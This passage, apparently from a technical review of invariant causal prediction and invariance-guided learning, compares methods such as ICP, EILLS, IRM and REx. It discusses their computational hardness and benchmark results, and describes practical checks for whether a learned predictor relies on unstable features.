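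*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) states the condition under which EILLS finds the causal coefficients. If a set of variables includes one correlated with Y's noise in the pooled data, the set's least-squares coefficients must differ between at least two environments. A finite number of environments, sometimes two, can satisfy this condition. The estimation error then shrinks as fast as in ordinary linear regression, but only for the global minimum of the objective. The only proven way to find that minimum takes time exponential in the number of variables.

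Gu and colleagues give an example that violates the condition. X1 and the noise in Y have variance 1/2, and X2 = hY + noise of variance 1, where h is 1/2 in one environment and 2 in the other. The slope of Y on X2 is 0.4 in both environments. Predicting Y from X2 has an average risk of 0.5, the same as predicting it from the true cause, X1, so EILLS does not favor X1 over X2. Such coincidences have probability zero if the environments' coefficients are drawn at random, but near-coincidences are hard to distinguish from exact ones in finite samples.

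The table compares the methods on four examples, assuming unlimited data and, for methods that use a penalty, an unlimited penalty. In the third example, which comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, the variances of X1 and of the noise in Y both change from 10 to 20. The fourth is the hospital example with a second test that responds half as strongly. The correct answer in all four is X1 with a weight of 1.

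| Method | Hospital example | Hidden trait, dose noise changes | Noise in Y changes | Test response changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICP | X1 | No set passes | No set passes | X1 |
| ICP's hypothesis for hidden causes | Empty | X1 | X2 | Empty |
| Causal Dantzig | X1 | X1 | X2 | 1.23 X1 − 0.19 X2 |
| NegDRO | Uses X1 and X2 | X1 | X2 | Uses X1 and X2 |
| EILLS | X1 | Empty | X1 | X1 |

No method gets all four right. Causal Dantzig is the better choice if hidden common causes are likely, and EILLS is better if Y's noise varies. When both are likely, none of these methods has a guarantee.

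### Why no fast search works in general

Gu and colleagues prove that finding an invariant set is NP-hard even when the distributions are fully known. Their problem is to decide, from the exact covariances of the inputs and Y in two environments, whether any non-empty set of inputs has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in both. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

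The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a regression problem. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Seven combinations of true and false satisfy each three-term clause. The proof creates one input for each combination, plus one special input, so ten clauses give 71 inputs.

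In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated and every least-squares coefficient is 1, whichever inputs are in the set. In the second, two inputs are correlated if they represent contradictory choices or belong to the same clause. The coefficients in the second environment are all 1 only if the set contains the special input and exactly one choice per clause, with no contradictions. Each invariant set therefore corresponds to one solution of the 3SAT puzzle. Anyone who could quickly decide whether such a set exists could quickly solve 3SAT.

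The problem is still hard when EILLS's identification condition guarantees an essentially unique invariant answer, though the proof then uses a randomized reduction. It is also hard under ICP's stronger condition on the whole distribution, and when each input is correlated with only a few others. Even approximating an invariant solution to within a relative squared error of 1/(20d), where d is the number of inputs, is hard, because an algorithm that always did so could be used to solve 3SAT.

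This result is about the worst case, so it does not show that typical hospital or gene data are hard. Checking a given set is still easy, since it takes one regression per environment. Stronger assumptions, such as Causal Dantzig's additive interventions, can remove the difficulty.

Gu and colleagues offer another method for cases where the direct causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. Each direct cause then has a stable slope when it is the only predictor. Under EILLS's condition, any variable correlated with Y's noise has a slope that varies. An analyst can therefore check the inputs one at a time and keep those with stable slopes. These include every direct cause, and perhaps other variables that add no bias.

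Their estimator turns this into a penalty. It minimizes half the pooled risk plus γ times a weighted sum of the absolute coefficients, where a variable's weight measures how much its best prediction of Y varies between environments. In the hospital example, after scaling the inputs to have an average square of 1, X1's weight is zero and X2's is about 0.61. As γ rises from 0 to 2/3, X2's coefficient on its original scale falls linearly from 2/7 to 0, and it stays at 0 for larger γ. V-REx did not remove X2 in this example at any penalty strength. Intermediate values of γ let an analyst keep a useful but unstable variable with a reduced coefficient.

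Checking one variable at a time can penalize a real cause when the causes are correlated. In the factory example where both years of service and the dose cause the illness, changing the dose's noise moves the dose's slope from 1.5 to 1.2. A second setting, k, lets the estimator use more computation to set the weights. With k at its highest value, the method needs no more assumptions than EILLS, but the computation is exponential again.

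### Using prediction error to choose and to search

Nguyen and Sabuncu's MMSE-ICP chooses between minimal invariant sets using an inequality about prediction error. Adding variables never raises the lowest achievable squared error. Once a predictor includes all the direct causes of Y, adding variables that are not effects of Y cannot lower this error. The direct causes are therefore the smallest set that achieves the lowest error among sets without effects of Y.

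Their theorem that MMSE-ICP finds all the direct causes whenever the environments affect each of them is not true in general. In the factory example where years of service X0 and the dose X1 are both direct causes and only the variance of X0 changes, the change reaches both causes, as the theorem requires. But {X0} is already invariant, so the algorithm skips every larger set that contains it and returns {X0}. The proof assumes that no smaller subset of the direct causes is invariant, which is a further condition on the environments.

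Keeping larger sets in the comparison would fix this example, because {X0, X1} has an error of 1 and {X0} has an error of 2. But it would cause a worse problem when no environment disturbs some effect of Y. That effect can be added to the direct causes without breaking invariance, and it lowers the error, so the algorithm would include it.

MMSE-ICP still tests an exponential number of sets. Nguyen and Sabuncu's faster version, fastICP, starts with all the variables. While the set fails the invariance test, fastICP removes the one or two variables whose removal makes the set look most invariant. Once the set passes, it removes variables one at a time as long as the set stays invariant, choosing the removal that leaves the lowest error. With 21 variables and 1,000 observations, ICP took about 1,794 seconds on average, MMSE-ICP about 1,806 and fastICP 0.39.

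Gu and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no general method based on invariance can run in polynomial time, so a search as fast as fastICP must fail on some problems. Because one wrong test can misdirect the rest of the search, fastICP also loses ICP's error guarantee.

In simulations with six candidate variables, Nguyen and Sabuncu drew 100 random graphs and 50 sets of coefficients for each, with 100 to 100,000 observations. When only one variable received an intervention, both MMSE-ICP and fastICP recovered the affected causes better than ICP. The comparison on 100 variables is less informative because ICP and MMSE-ICP searched only ten preselected variables, while fastICP could use them all. In the denser graphs, a target had an average of 27 direct causes, effects and other causes of those effects, so a search limited to ten was bound to miss many.

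Another test of fastICP used the yeast data from the original ICP study, with the same check against deletion experiments. Of fastICP's 30 most confident predictions, 20 were correct. With fewer than eight predictions, the methods performed about equally. Here too, fastICP searched 100 candidate genes per target and ICP only ten, so fastICP's advantage may come from the wider search rather than the new inequality.

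### A probability for each set

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, keep ICP's full invariance condition but replace accepting or rejecting sets with a probability for each set. Their method, Bayesian Invariant Prediction (BIP), starts from a prior probability p(z) for each set z and multiplies it by a likelihood ratio over all the data:

posterior probability of z ∝ p(z) × ∏ g(y | x_z) / pₑ(y | x_z)

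Here g is the distribution of Y given the variables in z when the environments are pooled, and pₑ is the corresponding distribution in environment e alone. If z is invariant, g and pₑ are equal and the ratio is 1. Otherwise g fits the data worse than pₑ, and the product shrinks as data accumulate.

In the hospital example with 100 patients from each hospital, the typical likelihood ratio for the empty set is about 1/25,000 of the ratio for {X1}, ignoring errors in estimating the distributions. For {X1, X2} it is about 1/190,000. With equal priors, {X1} gets nearly all the posterior probability.

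Wu and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the true set as data accumulate, and faster when the environments differ more, provided the invariant set is unique. When the hospitals differed only in their laboratories, the empty set and {X1} were both invariant, so both have a ratio of 1. With exact distributions and equal priors, each would keep a probability of one half, however many patients there were. These equal probabilities show the ambiguity more clearly than ICP's empty answer, but any preference between the two sets comes from the prior.

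Exact calculation still requires going through all 2^p sets of variables. For larger problems, Wu and colleagues approximate the posterior with one inclusion probability per variable. They applied this approximation to all 6,169 features in the yeast data and report higher accuracy than the other methods they compared, which had to preselect variables. Zhang and colleagues point out that such approximations are not guaranteed to be close to the best solution.

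### Searching subsets with mixed-integer programming

Zhang and colleagues still search over subsets, but they organize the search so that a solver can skip most of them. They keep the condition that ICP's linear tests check, which is that a set's least-squares coefficients and residual variance are the same in every environment. Their invariance score sums the squared differences in these quantities between environments, so it is zero only for sets that meet the condition.

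Each variable gets a 0/1 indicator of whether the set includes it. The solver first lets the indicators take fractional values, which gives an easier, convex problem whose minimum is a lower bound on the score. If the bound for a group of sets is higher than the best score found so far, the solver discards the whole group. If it stops early, the gap between the best score found and the lower bound limits how far that score can be from the optimum. The worst-case running time is still exponential, and the hardness theorem rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

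To estimate all of Y's direct causes, they minimize the pooled risk plus penalties for the score and the number of variables. This recovers the direct causes with high probability if the samples are large, the causal effects are not too small, and every set of variables that includes one correlated with Y's noise has coefficients or risks that change across environments.

Comparing risks as well as coefficients makes this condition weaker than EILLS's. In one of the paper's examples, an effect of Y has a slope of 1/2 in both environments, but its risk is 1 in one environment and 1.5 in the other. In simulations with 500 observations per environment and slightly perturbed coefficients, EILLS often included the effect. However, comparing risks requires Y's noise to have a fixed distribution, which EILLS does not require.

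The solver can also run a test that keeps ICP's cautious aim. A variable belongs to the intersection of all invariant sets exactly when no invariant set excludes it. For each variable, the solver finds the lowest score among sets without that variable, and a high minimum is evidence that the variable is a cause. Ten variables need ten searches instead of 1,024 subset tests. For large samples, the chance of naming any false cause is at most about α. The proof assumes that the collection of sets used to calibrate the test contains every invariant set without the variable. In practice, Zhang and colleagues build this collection by resampling and limit its size, so the collection could miss some of these sets and make the threshold too low.

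In simulations with ten variables, 500 observations per environment and 200 trials, these tests found more true causes than ICP and kept false causes within the 5% target. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to comparing coefficients directly, which ICP's test on pooled residuals does not do. This difference applies to Peters and colleagues' Method II, but their Method I does detect differences in coefficients.

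The larger comparison used ten environments with 500 observations each. Zhang and colleagues' estimator recovered the full set of causes more accurately as the number of variables grew, and was the fastest method below 50 variables. But the comparison was uneven, because ICP and BIP searched only ten preselected variables and EILLS only 15. There were 12 causes among 30 variables and 20 among 40, so ICP and BIP could not find all the causes once there were 30 variables, and EILLS could not once there were 40. The interventions also violated the assumptions of Causal Dantzig and NegDRO. Zhang and colleagues' estimator used a fast heuristic here that changes one variable at a time, so its answers lacked the solver's certificates.

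Their physical experiment is a fairer test, because there were only 11 candidate variables and the true causes were known. It used a light tunnel with a controllable light source, two rotating polarizers and several sensors. The target was an infrared reading, whose five direct causes were the red, green and blue light settings and the two polarizer angles. Zhang and colleagues drew three to ten environments from a reference condition and 19 interventions, took 1,000 observations from each, and repeated this 100 times.

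With more environments, their estimator achieved the highest F1 score, a measure that penalizes both missed and false causes. It selected far fewer false causes than EILLS. Their more conservative test selected even fewer, but its F1 score was below those of the two estimators and above those of the other methods. These results occurred even though the polarizer angles affect the reading nonlinearly, which violates the linear model. FAIR, a neural-network method designed for nonlinear effects, found no causes in this experiment after 10,000 training steps and more than 1,000 seconds, possibly because its optimization had not converged.

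## Checking a learned predictor: what the experiments show

Zhang and colleagues could check their answers because they knew what affects the sensor in the light tunnel. Analysts rarely know that much, so most evidence on how IRM and REx perform comes from simulations and image datasets to which researchers deliberately added a misleading feature.

### Recovering known weights

Arjovsky and colleagues compared IRM, ICP and ERM on simulated data with ten causes and ten effects of the target. The data come from three environments, each with 1,000 samples and a noise level set by a number e, which is 0.2, 2 or 5. The simulation has eight variants, which combine three choices: whether a hidden variable influences the causes, the target and the effects; whether the analyst sees the variables themselves or a linear mixture of them; and whether the target's noise or the effects' noise changes with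 e.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* measures the squared error in the weights on the causes and the size of the weights on the effects, which should be zero. It reports that IRM gave the most accurate weights in every variant, with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's in most cases. The linear theorem requires more than 12 environments to learn a representation of rank 10 from 20 inputs, so IRM did well with far fewer environments than the theorem requires.

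ICP made large errors on the causes and small ones on the effects, because it rejected most of the variables. This measure penalizes ICP's caution. When ICP returns the empty set, every weight is zero, which counts as a complete failure on the causes even though ICP has not wrongly identified any variable as a cause. Only one of the eight variants, with no hidden variable, no mixing and fixed noise in the target, meets ICP's usual assumptions. The comparison is good evidence that IRM estimates weights well under these conditions, but weak evidence against ICP as a cautious test for causes.

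*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* repeated the benchmark with seven trials per variant. The table covers the variants with no hidden variable and no mixing. It describes each variant by what changes, because the two papers appear to use the labels O and E in opposite senses.

| What changes between environments | Method | Error on causes | Error on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
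| Noise in the effects | IRM | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Noise in the effects | REx | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Noise in the target | IRM | 0.005 | 0.103 |
| Noise in the target | REx | 0.039 | 19.152 |

REx does about as well as IRM when the effects' noise varies, but very badly when the target's noise varies. In that case, as in the earlier example, requiring equal risks leads to a predictor that uses the effect instead of the cause. Krueger and colleagues show that with one cause and one effect, this predictor gives the effect a weight of 1/w, where w is how strongly the effect responds to the target. If w is 0.2, the weight is 5, which may be why the error is so large.

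IRM's success also depends on how much the relationship between the effect and the target varies across environments. A bachelor's thesis, *Can Invariant Risk Minimization resist the temptation of learning spurious correlations?* (van Lith, 2022), ran a similar simulation in which the correct weights are 1 on the causes and 0 on the effects. With varying target noise and e equal to 0.2, 2 and 5, the average squared error was 0.29 for IRM and 0.82 for ERM. When van Lith added 15 to each value of e, both methods had an error of 0.99. The spacing between the environments stayed the same, but in the one-cause version, the best weight on the effect now ranges only from 0.996 to 0.998, compared with 0.04 to 0.96 before.

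In another of these simulations, X2 was unrelated to the target, so ignoring it should have been easy. With 15 added to each e, IRM's error was 3.04 and ERM's was 0.23. Van Lith attributes IRM's larger error to a penalty that was too strong. Like the original paper, the thesis used the last training environment, which is the noisiest, to choose the penalty.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, a set of red and green digits. Arjovsky and colleagues label digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flip 25% of the labels at random. They choose each image's colour to match its final label, except in 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. A classifier that uses only colour is therefore right 85% of the time on average in training, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. One that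 uses only shape is right at most 75% of the time in both.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Robust optimization | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM and REx both clearly reduced the network's reliance on colour, while robust optimization barely did. The order of the first three rows means little, since V-REx leads IRM by 1.8 points and IRM's standard deviation is 2.5 points. A bigger problem is that these results depend on tuning on the test environment. The REx experiments reused the IRM paper's settings, and Krueger and colleagues strike through the results in their own table because of this tuning.

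Tuning on the test environment can select a classifier that always answers the opposite of what colour suggests. Such a classifier would score 90% there, well above what is possible using shape alone. When Krueger and colleagues later counted successful settings, they excluded any that scored higher in testing than in training, because those models had usually learned a rule of this kind.

Colored MNIST also can't show which invariance condition is best. The mix of shapes, the distribution of the label given the shape, and the risk of the shape classifier are the same in every environment. The shape classifier, which is the correct predictor, therefore satisfies all three conditions (full invariance, a shared optimal predictor and equal risks). Arjovsky and colleagues note that even matching the distribution of features given the label, a method they criticize elsewhere, could work as well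 as IRM on these images.

To separate the methods, Krueger and colleagues added covariate shift by varying the balance between the two classes, between particular digits, or between two versions of each colour. With the original settings, V-REx did better than IRM in every case. They then tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of shift. Under strong shift, IRM never exceeded 50% accuracy, while V-REx did in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three kinds of shift, respectively.

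V-REx can work where IRM apparently cannot, but only 2% of its settings work, and someone would have to find them without test data. Under milder shift, V-REx succeeded with fewer settings than IRM because it more often learned the opposite of colour.

Results also depend on the optimization method. Huh and Baidya trained IRMv1 on Colored MNIST with an ordinary penalty and got 73% accuracy in training and 23% in testing. The loss was 0.69 in both, the same as for a model that gives every image a probability of one half. The outputs had shrunk almost to zero, though their signs must often still have followed colour. IRMv1 reached 66% test accuracy when they instead used an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the training objective based on accumulated violations of the constraint.

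### Tuning without the test environment

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a suite for comparing methods that predict in unseen environments. They found that no method reliably beat ERM. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on the four data sets in the suite that require the least compute, choosing the settings using only data from the training environments. They compared the results with DomainBed's own figures for ERM and IRM. Among these data sets, VLCS combines four collections of photographs, PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and OfficeHome contains images of everyday objects in several styles.

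| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

DomainBed holds out each environment in turn and averages the results, so its 51.8% for IRM is not directly comparable with the earlier 66.9% and does not mean that IRM predicted at random. When DomainBed holds out the environment with reversed colours, a colour classifier scores 10%. When it holds out either of the others, colour predicts the label in opposite directions in the two remaining environments, so even ERM should learn shape and score about 75%. These three scores average 53%, close to all three results in the table. A classifier that always used shape would average 75%. IRM and V-REx therefore probably relied on colour when the reversed environment was held out, the only case where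 they were expected to improve on ERM.

The settings were chosen by validation accuracy, which would explain this. The validation images came from the same environments as the training images, where colour predicts the label more accurately than shape. Any penalty strong enough to make the network ignore colour also lowers validation accuracy, so that penalty would not be chosen.

Another option is to tune on a different problem. In an earlier experiment, Krueger and colleagues chose settings on VLCS and applied them unchanged to PACS. Over ten runs, the three methods performed almost equally, with REx averaging 71.1%, IRM 70.9% and ERM 70.6%.

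They had more success with simulated robots. They gave the robot's controller a noisy observation of its state plus a noise-free copy of part of that state, multiplied by 1 or 2 in the training environments and by 3 in testing. The copy helps predict rewards, but its relationship with them changes between environments. They tuned the methods on a pole-balancing task, then tested them on a walking task and a spinning task, where REx did better than both IRM and ERM. The misleading feature varied visibly between the training environments, and the test environment continued the trend. Photographs from different collections may offer neither advantage.

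Huh and Baidya found that neither IRM nor their own method, MRI, did significantly better than ERM on the real images in VLCS or in Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs with different natural backgrounds. They explain that both methods need environments with substantial overlap, which these data sets lack.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still compare new methods with IRM and REx, but they give little reason to expect either to beat ERM on standard image benchmarks. Some of the scores they report are also old. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, takes its baseline scores from earlier papers. IRM scores 83.5% on PACS there, against 85.5% for ERM, and most of the gap comes from cartoons and sketches. On VLCS, IRM scores 78.5% and ERM 77.5%.

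Separate validation environments do not clearly help either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports results on two data sets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, using the validation data that WILDS supplies from outside the training environments. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, IRM scored 60.9% and ERM 73.3%, with uncertainties of 15.3 and 9.9 points. On satellite images, IRM scored 51.1% and ERM 51.3%. The uncertainties on Camelyon17 are too large to conclude that IRM is worse than ERM, but neither data set shows a benefit from IRM.

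The same paper's method, MBDG, scored 94.8% on Camelyon17. It first learns how images change from one environment to another, then trains a classifier whose predictions stay the same under those changes. MBDG makes stronger use of the environments than IRM or REx because it models the variation between them instead of only penalizing its effect on the loss. The gain on the satellite images was only about one point, perhaps because the variation there is harder to model.

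Results outside image classification are more mixed. *RMBRec* (2026) tested three invariance penalties in a system that recommends items using several kinds of user behaviour. All three did better than the same system without a penalty, and REx did best. This is one system, and its designers were looking for a component to include in it, but the image benchmarks don't settle whether such penalties help with other kinds of data. *EmoPhone* (2026), a data set for detecting emotional states from phones and wearable devices, includes IRM and V-REx among its standard baselines. It uses the same network for each method so that any differences mainly reflect the training objective.

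*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) compared ordinary ERM on pooled data with DI-ERM, which gives the predictor information about the environment instead of trying to make it ignore the environment. Both methods used features from large pretrained models, namely CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and the image models DINOv2 and DINOv3. DI-ERM did better in most cases, but the improvement was marginal or absent for the largest models. One version of DI-ERM averaged 98.6% on PACS.

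That comparison did not concern IRM or REx, but it shows that any method has less than two points left to gain on PACS. The high scores may be partly due to pretraining on similar drawings and paintings, in which case these styles are no longer new environments for the model. Because ERM already does so well on PACS, the benchmark is not much use for testing invariance.

There is less evidence on text generation. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) states that researchers designed IRM, V-REx and related methods mainly for classification, and that nobody had adapted them to language generation with LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of extra weights. The paper proposes its own method for that setting, and the claimed gap helps justify it. Even so, results on coloured digits may not carry over to text generation.

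### Refit the last layer in each environment

Benchmark scores are little help in predicting performance on a new problem, so an analyst has to examine the predictor itself. Checks on training data can only detect relationships that change between the available environments, so if every hospital in the data uses the same laboratory test, a predictor that relies on it will pass.

The most direct check of IRM's condition is to freeze the representation and refit the final layer separately in each environment. If one predictor is optimal in every environment, the refitted weights should match each other and the original weights, up to sampling error. The refit should use data the network was not trained on, because a network that has memorized its training data has almost no error there for a refit to correct.

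The choice of layer affects the result of the check, as the table shows for the hospital example, where X1 is the toxin dose and X2 is the test reading. The first two columns of results treat the prediction as a single number and give the multiplier that would make it most accurate and how much its errors vary. The last column gives the result of refitting the weights on each input the predictor uses.

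| Weights on X1 and X2 | Best multiplier in hospitals 1 and 2 | Variance of errors | Refitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.71, 0.29 | 1.03 and 0.91 | 0.59 and 0.84 | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) |
| IRM's choice: 0.86, 0.17 | 1 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.81 | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) |
| One of REx's choices: 0.67, 0.17 | 1.24 and 1.20 | 0.83 and 0.83 | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) |
| X1 alone | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

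Rescaling the output does not detect the problem with IRM's predictor, because IRM already requires its predictor to pass this check. It does detect a problem with REx's predictor, whose predictions are too small in both hospitals. But the two multipliers are 1.24 and 1.20, and an analyst who only compared them with each other might think them close enough. Refitting a separate weight for each input detects the problem in all three predictors that use the test reading.

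This stricter version can raise false alarms. Suppose the last layer of a network receives both inputs but gives X2 a weight of exactly zero. The predictor then uses only X1, which is fine, but a free refit would bring X2 back and produce different weights in the two hospitals. The refit should therefore include only features that affect the prediction. In a large network, nearly every feature has some small weight, so deciding which ones to include is a matter of judgement.

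For classifiers, Arjovsky and colleagues use a version of the check that does not assume a linear final layer. They plot the actual frequency of a class against the network's output, with a separate curve for each environment. On Colored MNIST, the curves are closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they still separate at extreme outputs, where there are few images.

An analyst can make the plot without special software by sorting predictions into groups and comparing the frequencies. The colour classifier is correct 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. By a normal approximation, about 260 images per environment give a 90% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level.

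### Compare the errors, not just their average

REx trains for equal average losses, so equal losses are poor evidence that it has succeeded. The full distribution of the errors contains more information. In the hospital example, it can reveal that the errors of IRM's chosen predictor differ between hospitals, with variances of 0.73 and 0.81, though an analyst would need about 3,700 patients per hospital to detect the difference reliably.

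With Gaussian noise, however, REx's predictor passes the comparison. Its errors have a mean of zero and a variance of 5/6 in both hospitals, so their distributions are identical. The errors are still related to the predictions, so multiplying the predictions by about 1.2 would improve them. The analyst should therefore also compare the errors among patients with similar predictions, or plot the errors against each input the predictor uses.

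This comparison can also reject a good predictor, because a change in the target's noise changes the spread of the errors even if the predictor uses only the true cause. If the spread differs but the average error at each prediction does not, that suggests the noise has changed, which would favour IRM over ICP and REx.

Average loss measures invariance better than accuracy alone. Huh and Baidya used a second version of Colored MNIST with 10% label noise, where colour always matches the label in one training environment and matches it 80% of the time in the other. IRMv1 and MRI had similar accuracy in the test environment (91% and 90%), but IRMv1's loss rose from 0.17 in training to 0.47 in testing, while MRI's rose only from 0.25 to 0.29.

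The misleading feature can affect a classifier's confidence without changing its decisions, as in Kamath and colleagues' example. This may not matter to someone who needs only the decisions, but it matters to a doctor who uses the predicted probability to decide on treatment.

### Hold out a whole environment

A random validation set contains the same misleading relationships as the training data. Training on all environments but one, and testing on the one left out, is closer to the real task of predicting in a new environment. Rotating the held-out environment is better than always using the same one, judging by van Lith's results from choosing the penalty on the noisiest environment.

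Which predictor looks better can depend on whether the analyst compares average or worst-case risk. In the hospital example, the best weights for the first hospital give a risk of 1.25 in the second, and the best weights for the second give 0.68 in the first. X1 alone has a risk of 1 in both. Using the test reading therefore gives a slightly lower average risk (0.965 against 1) but a higher worst-case risk (1.25 against 1). The analyst should decide which of these matters before seeing the results.

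With only two environments, this check cannot assess V-REx, because holding one out leaves one for training, and the variance of a single risk is always zero. It cannot assess IRM either, because a least-squares fit to that one environment already makes IRM's penalty zero. Tuning either method this way therefore requires at least three environments, and three leave only two for each training run.

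Holding out an environment can also give false reassurance. On Colored MNIST, a colour classifier trained on either of the two training environments scores 80% or 90% in the other, while a shape classifier scores 75%, so both tests favour colour. The only warning is that the colour classifier's accuracy differs by ten points between the environments, while the shape classifier's accuracy is the same in both. Holding out an environment tests a predictor on changes of roughly the size already present in the data, not on a reversal that none of the environments contains.

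### Vary the penalty without looking at test data

No single penalty value is reliable, so the analyst should train with a range of values. For each value, the analyst should use held-out data from the training environments to record quantities such as the average risk, the differences in risk between environments and the refitted weights. The analyst should not simply choose the value with the lowest average risk, because that value is usually near zero.

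In the hospital example, raising β above 40 no longer reduces the weight V-REx puts on the test reading. The best multipliers for its output are 1.03 and 1.02 at β = 40, and 1.24 and 1.20 with an unlimited penalty, so the analyst can see from the training data alone that the extra penalty makes the predictions too small. This check does not show that the predictor at β = 40 still uses the wrong variable, so the analyst also has to refit the separate inputs.

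On a problem like Colored MNIST, a successful penalty would lower training accuracy from about 85% to about 75% and make accuracy similar across environments. A fall to 50% would mean the network was predicting no better than chance. With real data, nobody knows in advance what accuracy the stable features allow, so a moderate fall could mean either that the network has dropped a misleading feature or that it has lost a useful one.

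The timing of the penalty should be treated the same way as its strength. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues got the best results by raising the penalty sharply after about 100 passes through the data, and significantly worse results with an exponential schedule. Each setting also needs several runs with different random starting points, because a single good run is weak evidence when results vary as much as IRM's did on Camelyon17.

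### Change the suspected feature directly

When an analyst already suspects a particular feature, such as colour or the staining of a tissue slide, removing it is a natural baseline. On Colored MNIST, ordinary ERM on grayscale images scored 73.0% in the test environment, better than any of the invariance methods, and had no penalty to tune.

If removal is impractical, the analyst can alter the feature and see whether the prediction changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* did this on Camelyon17 with a learned model of how the images vary between environments. MBDG's predictions were fairly stable under these changes, while those of ERM and IRM were much less stable. Unlike the other checks, this one can expose dependence on a feature whose relationship with the target was the same in every training environment. But it covers only features that the analyst can alter realistically,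 and an edit that also changes the diseased tissue would make a good predictor look unstable.
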